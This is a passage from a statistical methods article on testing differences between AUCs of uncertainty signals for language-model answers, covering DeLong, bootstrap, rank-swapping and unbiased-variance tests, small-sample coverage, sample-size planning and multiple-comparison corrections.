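The paper calls agreement "substantially weaker" than stated confidence. The gap for DeepSeek is large, at 0.191, but the evidence for it is only moderate. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives standard errors of about 0.048 and 0.096 for the two AUCs. The z statistic would be 1.8 (p ≈ 0.07) if the AUCs were uncorrelated and 2.3 (p ≈ 0.02) if their correlation were 0.5. For the gap of 0.036 between stated confidence and P(True), a correlation of 0.5 gives a z of only 0.6.

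To see whether agreement adds anything to stated confidence, the researchers resampled the questions 2,000 times. For DeepSeek, averaging the two signals raised the AUC by 0.017, with a 95 percent interval from −0.029 to 0.086. For Sonnet, it lowered the AUC by 0.011, with an interval from −0.089 to 0.063. They call the intervals descriptive and write that, with so few errors, "we do not claim adequately powered equivalence tests". That caution is right, but their conclusion that the average "fails to generalize" across the two models is bolder. Both intervals include every value from −0.029 to 0.063, including zero, so averaging might well have the same small effect on both models.

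Rewording the prompt for P(True) also moved the AUCs. With the answers held fixed, a paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUC from 0.920 to 0.944 and lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927. Asking Sonnet for the probability of being wrong gave 0.909. On Sonnet, P(True) has a higher AUC than stated confidence with the original wording, but a lower one with either of the others. With eight errors, each contributes up to 0.125 to the AUC, so a shift of 0.05 could come from one error moving less than half the length of the ranking.

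The paper's smallest sample is a set of biographical claims, of which Wikipedia supported 83 and contradicted five. Stated confidence had an AUC of 0.884 on these claims. Each false claim has a fifth of the weight in that figure, and the model gave one of the five a confidence of at least 90 percent. Resampling wouldn't fix the shortage of false claims, because about one resample in 170 would contain none and its AUC would be undefined.

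### What simulations show about small samples

Simulations can measure how often an interval contains the true AUC, because the researcher chooses the true value. Kampf and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per setting from two normal distributions and computed a nominal 95 percent DeLong interval for each:

| Cases in each class | True AUC 0.76 | True AUC 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.3% | 79.1% |
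| 100 | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| 1,000 | 95.1% | 95.0% |

Small samples make the DeLong test less reliable when the signal is good. This is probably partly because a good signal often separates ten cases from ten others perfectly or almost perfectly, which makes the estimated variance far too small. Some signals in the trivia study are this good, with AUCs above 0.9.

These samples were balanced, whereas errors are usually much rarer than right answers. Banks have a similar problem when they test credit scores, since few borrowers default in any one year. Tasche (2009), in *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves*, simulated 250 borrowers who repaid and between 5 and 50 who defaulted, using a score with a true AUC of 0.716. For each number of defaults, he drew 100 samples and computed an interval from the normal approximation and another from a bootstrap:

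| Defaults | Normal intervals containing the true AUC | Bootstrap intervals containing the true AUC | Normal intervals containing 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88 | 82 | 47 |
| 10 | 87 | 86 | 27 |
| 15 | 92 | 88 | 13 |
| 20 | 95 | 95 | 10 |
| 25 | 93 | 93 | 0 |

Both kinds of interval came close to their nominal 95 percent coverage once there were about 20 defaults. With only 100 samples per row, differences of two or three points mean little. The last column counts the samples in which the evaluator couldn't tell a moderately good score from a useless one. With five defaults, this happened in almost half the samples.

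The bootstrap did worse with few defaults because it had so few to resample. Five defaults allow only 126 different resamples, no matter how many times you draw. In 1,000 draws, Tasche found 117 different resamples on average, and only 52 when two of the five defaults had the same score. Ties also made the intervals less reliable in the main simulation. When he replaced the continuous score with 17 rating grades, the normal intervals for five defaults contained the true AUC in 81 samples and the bootstrap intervals in 74.

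Both studies concern a single AUC. A 2017 master's thesis, *Comparing the Structural Components Variance Estimator and U-Statistics Variance Estimator*, simulated comparisons of two AUCs at many sample sizes and found that the DeLong variance estimate becomes more biased as the two signals become more correlated. Tests that used an unbiased estimate controlled false positives better and had more power.

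The unbiased variance estimate for a single AUC also works for the gap between two AUCs if we replace each placement value with the difference between the two signals' placement values, and the variance of a single pair's score with the variance of the difference in pair scores. In the ten-answer example, this estimate is 0.0156, while the DeLong formula gives 0.0200. Using the unbiased estimate lowers the standard error from 0.1415 to 0.125, raises z from 1.47 to 1.67, and lowers p from 0.14 to about 0.10.

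Correlation probably matters because two very similar signals disagree only on pairs of answers that are close together in the ranking. Those disagreements go in both directions and largely cancel when we average them into placement values. The variance from individual pairs then makes up a larger share of the total, and the DeLong formula overstates this part. The thesis recommends the unbiased estimate whenever possible. It takes little compute, but Chen and colleagues found that with 50 cases in each class, the choice of estimate changed the false positive rate by less than half a percentage point.

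Research on suicide prevention suggests that the test needs many more errors. In *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*, Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025) examined whether the AUC becomes unreliable whenever the event rate is low or only when the number of events is small. They took the records of about three million mental health patients, with 149 predictors, and simulated outcomes at rates of roughly 0.5, 0.9 and 1.8 percent. They then trained three kinds of model on samples of 5,000 to a million patients, with 2,500 samples per setting, and compared the cross-validated AUC with the AUC on 1.6 million new cases.

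The bias of the AUC and the coverage of its confidence intervals depended on the number of events, and the event rate had no separate effect. Both were stable by about 1,837 events. The journal version of *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025) reports almost no bias with 1,000 events.

The finding that rarity alone does no harm agrees with the Hanley-McNeil formula and should carry over to language models. The threshold of 1,000 should not carry over, at least for signals that need no training. These simulations also used the events to train a model with 149 predictors, and logistic regression did badly when there were no more events than predictors. The AUC of a fixed signal is unbiased even with a single error, though very imprecise. The threshold is more relevant to a probe trained and cross-validated on the same answers. In their smallest samples, Minus and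 colleagues also had to drop some of their ten folds because those folds contained no events.

### Sample size for a given gap

Having enough errors for a valid test doesn't mean having enough to detect a difference. When right answers are plentiful, the number of wrong answers needed is approximately

m = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B) / gap²

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the wrong answers' ideal placement values and r is the correlation between the two AUCs. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5 percent level, and the 0.84 to a power of 80 percent, meaning that the test detects a true gap of this size four times in five.

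For AUCs of 0.80 and 0.75, the Hanley-McNeil assumption gives variances of 0.0711 and 0.0804. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is 0.0759, so the test needs m = 7.85 × 0.0759/0.0025 ≈ 238 wrong answers. The small contribution from the right answers raises this to about 240. A model with a 2 percent error rate has to answer about 12,000 questions to make that many errors.

The requirement depends heavily on the gap and on the correlation. These are the approximate numbers of wrong answers needed when the better signal has an AUC of 0.80:

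| AUC of the other signal | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 124 | 62 | 25 |
| 0.75 | 476 | 238 | 96 |
| 0.78 | 2,870 | 1,440 | 575 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of errors needed. The correlation is usually unknown in advance, but a pilot sample or earlier results with similar signals can provide an estimate. The figure of 25 is the least reliable because the normal approximation is poor with so few errors.

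With nine wrong and 90 right answers, the test would detect the difference between AUCs of 0.80 and 0.75 only about 8 percent of the time, hardly more often than it would reject if the AUCs were equal. An observed gap would have to be at least 0.18 to reach significance, nearly four times the true gap, and about one in thirteen significant results would favour the worse signal. If researchers mostly publish significant differences, the published differences from small test sets will be exaggerated. Bentegeac and colleagues found a gap of 0.17 in their medical licensing study, where GPT-4o made about 277 errors. Under these assumptions, that is just enough errors to detect a gap of 0.05.

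Some evaluators need to show that the gap is large enough to matter, which takes more data. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) gives a formula for how many cases are needed for the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed a chosen value. Even if the true AUCs are as far apart as 0.9 and 0.7, the formula gives 446 cases, including 223 wrong answers, for an 80 percent chance that the interval for the difference stays above 0.15. The interval stayed above that value in 82 percent of 10,000 simulated studies of that size.

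An agreement score may take twenty extra samples per answer, but the evaluator doesn't have to compute it for all 12,000 answers. A random subset of the right answers gives the same AUC on average, because the AUC doesn't depend on the proportion of right to wrong answers. With all 240 wrong answers and 1,200 randomly chosen right ones, the standard error of the gap is only about 4 percent higher than with the full set. The evaluator still has to label all 12,000 answers to find the wrong ones, so using a subset helps most when labeling is easy and the signals take a lot of computation.

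### Harder questions as a source of errors

Models get more of the harder questions wrong, so using harder questions reduces the total number of answers needed. At an error rate of 20 percent, comparing AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.75 takes about 1,320 answers instead of 12,000. Sampling several answers to each question, or pooling answers from several models, also adds errors. But errors on the same question tend to be correlated, so they add less information than the same number of independent errors.

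However, harder questions change the population, which may change the AUCs. Suppose a company's users ask 9,000 easy questions, of which the model gets 1 percent wrong (90 errors), and 1,000 hard ones, of which it gets 20 percent wrong (200 errors). Signal C gives every hard question the same high uncertainty and every easy one the same low uncertainty. Signal D gives a wrong answer a higher uncertainty than a right one 75 percent of the time, regardless of whether each question is easy or hard.

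| Test set | Wrong answers | AUC of C | AUC of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 questions | 290 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Hard questions only | 200 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Across all the questions, 63 percent of pairs have a hard wrong answer and an easy right one, and signal C ranks all of these correctly. The hard questions alone contain no such pairs, and C is useless on them. A DeLong test on just the hard questions would very probably find D significantly better, but that result would not hold for the questions that users ask.

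Pooling easy and hard benchmarks in arbitrary proportions creates a similar problem. Cherif reports AUCs over all 600 answers from the three domains, with 0.688 for the best method and 0.638 for the next. Because of the 37-fold difference in error rates, these AUCs partly reflect how well each method separates the difficult domain from the others, just as Pinocchio's pooled AUC partly reflected how well it separated benchmarks. A different mix of domains could change the ranking of the methods.

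An evaluator can oversample hard questions and correct for it with weights. In the example, the evaluator could use all 1,000 hard questions and a random 1,000 of the 9,000 easy ones, and count each easy answer nine times in the AUC. On average, this gives 200 hard errors and ten easy ones. The weighted AUC estimates the value for the original mix of questions, but the ten easy errors carry 31 percent of the weight, so the sample is less informative than 210 equally weighted errors. A standard approximation, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives an effective sample size of about 83 errors. That is still better than the 58 errors expected from 2,000 questions drawn at random. The ordinary DeLong formula does not account for such weights, so the evaluator has to estimate the standard error by resampling within each group of questions.

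The groups have to be based on something known before the model answers, such as the topic or the success rate of other models. Checking only the answers with the highest values of signal A would find errors quickly, but it would leave out the errors that A missed and narrow the range of A more than that of B. Both AUCs would then be computed only on answers selected using A.

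## Which other tests repair which failure?

The DeLong test estimates the standard error of the gap between two AUCs from placement values, then treats the gap as normally distributed. Both steps are approximations that get worse when the test set contains few errors. The alternatives replace one of these steps, and some also handle data that don't fit the DeLong formula. None of them adds information to a test set that has too few errors.

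### The paired bootstrap

The paired bootstrap applies the resampling method for differing labels to answers with a shared error label. The evaluator draws answers with replacement, keeping each answer's label and both its signals together, and recomputes the gap a few thousand times. The widely used R package *pROC* (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011) divides the observed gap by the standard deviation of the resampled gaps and computes the p-value from the normal distribution. The middle 95 percent of the resampled gaps gives an interval that doesn't assume a normal distribution.

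By default, pROC's bootstrap resamples the wrong and right answers separately, which keeps m and n fixed. Resampling all the answers together lets the number of errors vary, as it would with new questions. If a large test set contains three errors, about 5 percent of these resamples contain none (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05), and their AUC is undefined. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), which compares a model's verification of its own answers with a score based on token probability, discards such resamples. Fixing m avoids undefined AUCs but doesn't make three errors more informative. They can form only ten different resamples, and one draw in nine consists of the same error three times.

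When m and n are fixed, the bootstrap variance can be calculated without random draws. *Nonparametric Methods in Comparing Two Correlated ROC Curves* (Bandos, 2005) gives a closed formula for the variance that the bootstrap approaches as the number of resamples grows. For the ten invented answers, this variance is 0.0185, so the standard error is 0.136 and p is about 0.13, compared with 0.14 from the DeLong test.

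Robin and colleagues found that p-values from the DeLong and bootstrap tests agreed closely in simulations. The bootstrap is therefore a poor remedy for the DeLong test's problems when errors are rare, and Tasche found the same with intervals for small numbers of loan defaults. The bootstrap fails completely when a signal perfectly separates correct answers from errors, because every resample is perfectly separated too and the interval has zero width.

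*Exact Comparison of Explanatory Strength of Two Dependent Predictors* (Mrkvička and Radimský, 2026) criticizes the paired bootstrap more broadly, because it measures variation around the observed difference instead of around zero. In simulations with 30 observations, a nominal 5 percent test rejected a true null hypothesis about 8 percent of the time for ordinary correlations and about 2 percent for another measure of dependence. The simulations didn't include the AUC. The closest measure tested was Kendall's rank correlation, which also counts correctly ordered pairs. For that measure, the bootstrap was too cautious in small samples and when the predictors were strongly correlated.

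The bootstrap's main advantage is that it is flexible enough to keep two different labels with each question, resample whole clusters, or compare only part of the ROC curve. Robin and colleagues used it to compare parts of the curve for a clinical score and a blood protein as predictors of a poor outcome in 141 patients with bleeding in the brain. At false positive rates below 10 percent, the two partial areas were 3.1 and 3.0 percent, out of a possible 10 (p = 0.8). At true positive rates above 90 percent, they were 4.3 and 1.4 percent (p = 0.005). Only the first comparison mattered to the doctors, because they needed few false alarms.

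A bootstrap measures only the uncertainty from the steps it repeats. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false answers, reports an AUC of 0.595 for the stated confidence of a small Llama model on the TruthfulQA questions, with a bootstrap interval from 0.512 to 0.669. The resampling keeps the generated answers, their labels and the fitted detectors fixed, as well as each signal's orientation, which is set beforehand on the full test set. The paper rightly describes these intervals as estimates of finite-sample uncertainty, not as tests between pairs of signals.

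### Swapping the two signals' ranks

A permutation test simulates a world in which it makes no difference which signal is which. Bandos, Rockette and Gur (2005), in *A permutation test sensitive to differences in areas for comparing ROC curves*, developed the version for AUCs:

1. Rank all the answers by signal A, and again by signal B, so that both signals are on the same scale.
2. Toss a coin for each answer. On heads, swap its two ranks.
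3. Recompute the two AUCs and their gap.
4. Repeat B times. The p-value is (1 + the number of permuted gaps at least as large as the observed one, in either direction) / (B + 1).

Adding one to both numbers counts the observed data as one of the permutations, so the p-value can never be zero.

Ten answers have only 1,024 patterns of swaps, few enough to count them all. With half credit for ties, 216 patterns produce a gap of at least 0.208 in either direction, so p = 216/1,024 ≈ 0.21. Bandos and colleagues also provide a large-sample approximation, which divides the gap by its standard deviation over all permutations. Here that gives 0.208/0.151 = 1.38 and p ≈ 0.17.

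The null hypothesis of the rank-swapping test is that the two signals are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their ranks on any answer wouldn't change the probability of the data. This is stronger than equal AUCs, because two signals whose ROC curves cross can have the same AUC without being exchangeable. Kooklan (2026) makes this distinction in *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels*, which compared predictions for twelve findings on 58 knee scans. Some findings had as few as nine positive cases, and Kooklan chose rank swapping because a normal approximation was doubtful. A small p-value from this test, Kooklan writes, shows that the two sets of scores rank the scans differently in a way that favours one of them. Kooklan also ran a DeLong-type test, which doesn't assume exchangeability.

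Mrkvička and Radimský present a similar swapping test as an exact test of equal predictive strength, but the test requires exchangeability, which equal strength doesn't imply. Their simulations couldn't have revealed the problem, because the two predictors were symmetric whenever the null hypothesis was true. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) considers a related comparison, between one model's AUCs in two separate groups of people. It shows that if only the AUCs are equal, an ordinary permutation test isn't valid in general, even in large samples. Dividing the difference by its estimated standard error in every permutation makes the test valid. The same adjustment seems sensible for paired signals, although the proof concerns independent groups.

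For paired signals, the damage may be small in practice. Hossain and Sumi simulated 36 settings with crossing ROC curves and equal AUCs, and the test of Bandos and colleagues rejected in 4.1 to 6.5 percent of samples. But every setting had equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, whereas a capable language model gives far more right answers than wrong ones.

The evidence on power is mixed. Bandos and colleagues report that their permutation test is more powerful than the conventional nonparametric test in the small samples typical of medical imaging. Hossain and Sumi found a slight advantage for the DeLong test in most settings. With 20 patients per class, true AUCs of 0.60 and 0.70 and a correlation of 0.25, the DeLong test detected the difference in 15.3 percent of samples and the permutation test in 12.7 percent. But the DeLong test also rejected more often when both AUCs were 0.60,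 in 7.4 percent of samples compared with 6.5 percent, so some of its extra power probably comes from extra false positives.

*A distribution-free procedure for comparing receiver operating characteristic curves* (Venkatraman and Begg, 1996) describes an older permutation test for any difference between the curves. It also swaps ranks, but it measures the distance between the curves instead of the difference in area. For every possible number of flagged answers, the test compares how many answers each signal classifies correctly. It then adds up the absolute differences, so an advantage at one threshold can't cancel a disadvantage at another. In the brain-bleeding study, this test gave p = 0.004 when comparing the clinical score with the blood protein. It is useful for checking whether two signals behave differently at all, but a significant result doesn't show which one is better.

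Ties complicate both tests. Swapping ranks for only some answers creates ties even between continuous signals. For example, if we swap only w1's ranks of 10 and 8, w1 ties with r1, which already has rank 8 under signal A. Venkatraman and Begg break such ties at random, so the p-value can change slightly from run to run. Giving ties half credit avoids this extra randomness. Mrkvička and Radimský's version must often create ties too, because it also swaps ranks for only some observations, although they say it introduces none.

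Signals that start out with many ties raise a more basic problem, because a stated confidence with three values and a token probability with thousands can't be exchangeable, even if their AUCs are equal. The test is then no longer exact, and its p-value is approximate like the others. *A modified sign test for comparing paired ROC curves* (Braun and Alonzo, 2008) avoids exchanging the signals by shuffling the error labels within each one, so the two signals can have different scales.

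Rank swapping produces a usable null distribution even when one signal separates the classes perfectly, but it can't compensate for having too few errors. With three errors and thousands of right answers, the permuted AUC gap depends mostly on whether each error's ranks are swapped. In a quarter of permutations, either all three errors are swapped or none are, so three errors that favour signal A are weak evidence for it.

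### The unbiased variance

The DeLong formula overstates the variance that comes from individual pairs of answers. This variance enters the placement values of both classes, so on average it counts twice. For the gap, the unbiased estimate is

Var = [(n/m) · Σᵢ (D(i) − gap)² + (m/n) · Σⱼ (D(j) − gap)² − s²] / [(m − 1)(n − 1)]

D is again the difference in an answer's placement value, A minus B. The first sum runs over the wrong answers and the second over the right ones. s² is the variance of each pair's score under A minus its score under B, taken over all mn pairs with mn as the divisor. For the ten answers, the formula gives (0.198 + 0.181 − 0.144)/15 = 0.0156.

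The tests described so far give these results for the same gap of 0.208:

| Test | Standard error | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeLong | 0.142 | 1.47 | 0.14 |
| Paired bootstrap, m and n fixed | 0.136 | 1.53 | 0.13 |
| Unbiased variance | 0.125 | 1.67 | 0.10 |
| Rank swapping, normal approximation | 0.151 | 1.38 | 0.17 |
| Rank swapping, all 1,024 patterns | – | – | 0.21 |

The choice of test matters for ten answers, but an evaluator who runs all five tests and reports the smallest p-value will get too many false positives.

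The unbiased estimate still relies on the normal approximation, requires at least two answers in each class, and is zero if both signals separate the classes perfectly.

Donald Bamber published an unbiased estimate of the variance of a single AUC in 1975, and Cho, Matthews and Harel (2018) give it in *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*. For signal A it comes to 0.0167, the same as Brunner and Konietschke's estimate. Cho and colleagues also describe their own revision of the Hanley-McNeil formula as unbiased. That seems to be a mistake, because the revised formula gives 0.0301 for signal A and is too high on average. *An Unbiased Variance Estimator of a K-sample U-statistic with Application to AUC* proposes a faster calculation that repeatedly splits the data into parts. In simulations, it performed about as well as the bootstrap and the jackknife,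 or better. But its definition of the AUC gives ties no credit, so it would need adapting for stated confidences.

### Intervals for AUCs near 1

A logit transformation prevents impossible limits, such as the 1.12 in signal A's DeLong interval, by moving the calculation to an unbounded scale:

1. Compute logit(AUC) = ln[AUC / (1 − AUC)].
2. Divide the standard error of the AUC by AUC(1 − AUC) to get the standard error on the new scale.
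3. Add and subtract 1.96 of these standard errors, and transform both ends back.

For signal A, the logit is 1.61 and its standard error is 0.144/0.139 = 1.04. Transforming back gives an interval from 0.39 to 0.97. It extends further below the estimate than above it, as expected for an estimate near the top of the scale.

Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, tested intervals for the AUC with and without a logit transformation on 10,000 simulated samples per setting. With 20 cases per class and a true AUC of 0.9, nominal 95 percent intervals without the transformation contained the true value 89 percent of the time. Logit intervals contained it up to 96 percent of the time in small samples and about 95 percent of the time with 100 or 200 cases in total. They were less reliable when the two classes' scores had unequal spread, and their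 median coverage fell to 89 percent when the sick patients' scores had the smaller spread.

Kottas and colleagues also propose a modified Wald interval for readers who have only a published AUC and the total number of cases N. The interval's variance is AUC(1 − AUC)/(0.75N − 1). It works fairly well when the classes are about the same size, but its median coverage was only 76 percent when one class had nine times as many cases as the other. Many language models are right about nine times in ten, so the interval is unsuitable for them. For nine wrong and 90 right answers and an AUC of 0.80, it gives a standard error of 0.047, about half the 0.091 from the Hanley-McNeil formula.

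Neither method handles perfect separation, where the estimated AUC is 1. The logit is then infinite, and the modified Wald interval has zero width. A continuity-corrected version subtracts 1/(2N), so 20 errors and 20 right answers would give a lower limit of 0.9875, which is far too high. Cho and colleagues mention a 2002 exact method by Obuchowski and Lieber for AUCs close to 1.

The logit and modified Wald intervals are for a single AUC, so checking whether two of them overlap can't replace a paired test. Yue (2011), in *Nonparametric Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multiple Comparisons of Correlated Areas*, builds an interval for the gap from the logit limits of each AUC and their correlation. Let l and u be the lower and upper limits of each AUC, and r the correlation between the two AUCs. The lower limit of the gap is

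gap − √[(AUC_A − l_A)² + (u_B − AUC_B)² − 2r · (AUC_A − l_A)(u_B − AUC_B)]

The upper limit adds the square root instead, using u_A − AUC_A and AUC_B − l_B. Signal B's logit interval is 0.26 to 0.89 and the correlation is 0.67, so the interval for the gap is −0.12 to 0.50, compared with DeLong's −0.07 to 0.49. This method also fails if either signal separates the classes perfectly.

### Ten signals and forty-five pairs

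Ten signals form 45 pairs. If all ten had the same true AUC, testing every pair at the 5 percent level would produce 2.25 false positives on average. Holm's method, whose thresholds start at 0.05/45, limits the probability of any false positive to 5 percent.

*The First Token Knows* compares its first-token signal with three competitors on six combinations of model and dataset. Each p-value is the share of 1,000 bootstrap resamples in which the competitor does better. Of the 18 comparisons, 13 have p < 0.05. When applied to all 18 as one family, Holm's method leaves nine of them significant. The tenth-smallest p-value is 0.008, above its threshold of 0.05/9 = 0.0056.

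The number of resamples also matters when there are many comparisons. A permutation test with 500 repetitions can't give a p-value below 1/501, or about 0.002. The first threshold in Holm's method for 45 pairs is 0.0011, so no pair could be significant. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), which studies stated confidence in machine translation, collects 10,000 bootstrap values per comparison before applying Holm's method.

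An evaluator with ten signals who chooses one as the reference before seeing the results needs only nine comparisons instead of 45. Token probability is a natural choice because it requires no extra generation. With nine comparisons, the first threshold is 0.0056, which requires a |z| of 2.77 instead of 3.26. If two signals have true AUCs of 0.80 and 0.75 with a correlation of 0.5, the evaluator needs about 400 wrong answers for an 80 percent chance of passing the first threshold with a reference signal, and about 510 when comparing all pairs. A single planned test needs 238.

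*A closed max-t test for multiple comparisons of areas* (2022) describes a method that is always at least as powerful as Holm's. The method accounts for correlations between the test statistics and for logical links between the hypotheses, such as that if A equals B and B equals C, then A must equal C.

Holm's method doesn't help if the evaluator tests only the signal that came out best. Suppose ten signals all have a true AUC of 0.75, each estimate has a standard error of 0.03, and any two estimates have a correlation of 0.5. On average, the highest estimate will be about 0.78 and the lowest about 0.72. A DeLong test between these two would give an average z of about 2.2, even though the signals are equally good.

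*Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) makes this kind of selection. For each of four models, it compares the strongest perturbation method with the strongest self-evaluation method, using a paired bootstrap. The AUC gaps range from 0.058 to 0.177, with adjusted p-values below 0.001. Holm's method corrects for testing four models, but not for picking the strongest method in each family. A second test in the paper is more convincing because it compares the weakest perturbation method with the strongest self-evaluation method, so the selection works against the paper's claim. The difference is still significant for three of the four models.

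The simplest remedy is to choose the best signal on one set of questions and test it on another. In *Multiple comparisons with the best ROC curve*, Hsu, Qiu and colleagues (2004) instead compare every AUC with the true best, without assuming that the signal with the highest observed AUC is the best. This can rule out some signals and leave several that could be the best.

### Failures and remedies

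| Failure | Remedy | What no test repairs |
|---|---|---|
| The signals have differing labels | Use each question's influence on both AUCs, or resample questions with both labels | The gap mixes the quality of the signals with the difficulty of detecting different errors |
| The grader's mistakes follow a signal | None; compare the gap under human and automatic labels | The gap itself is biased |
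| Answers form clusters | Use Obuchowski's variance, or resample whole clusters | Too few clusters |
| A signal was trained on the test answers | Test on new answers; for one added input, test its coefficient | One fitted signal can't show which training method is better |
| Many ties | Give half credit; if few answers differ between two-valued signals, use an exact McNemar test | Distinctions that a coarse signal doesn't make |
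| Few errors | Use the unbiased variance, rank swapping or logit-based limits | Too little information; only more errors help |
| Many comparisons | Choose a reference signal in advance, or use Holm's method or the max-t test | A winner picked and tested on the same answers needs new answers |

A published comparison of two uncertainty signals should state:

- the number of wrong answers (m) and right answers (n)
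- the number of distinct values of each signal
- the number of clusters, and what defines them
- the source of the error labels, and any check of them against human judgement
- the difference between the AUCs, with its confidence interval and the method used to compute it
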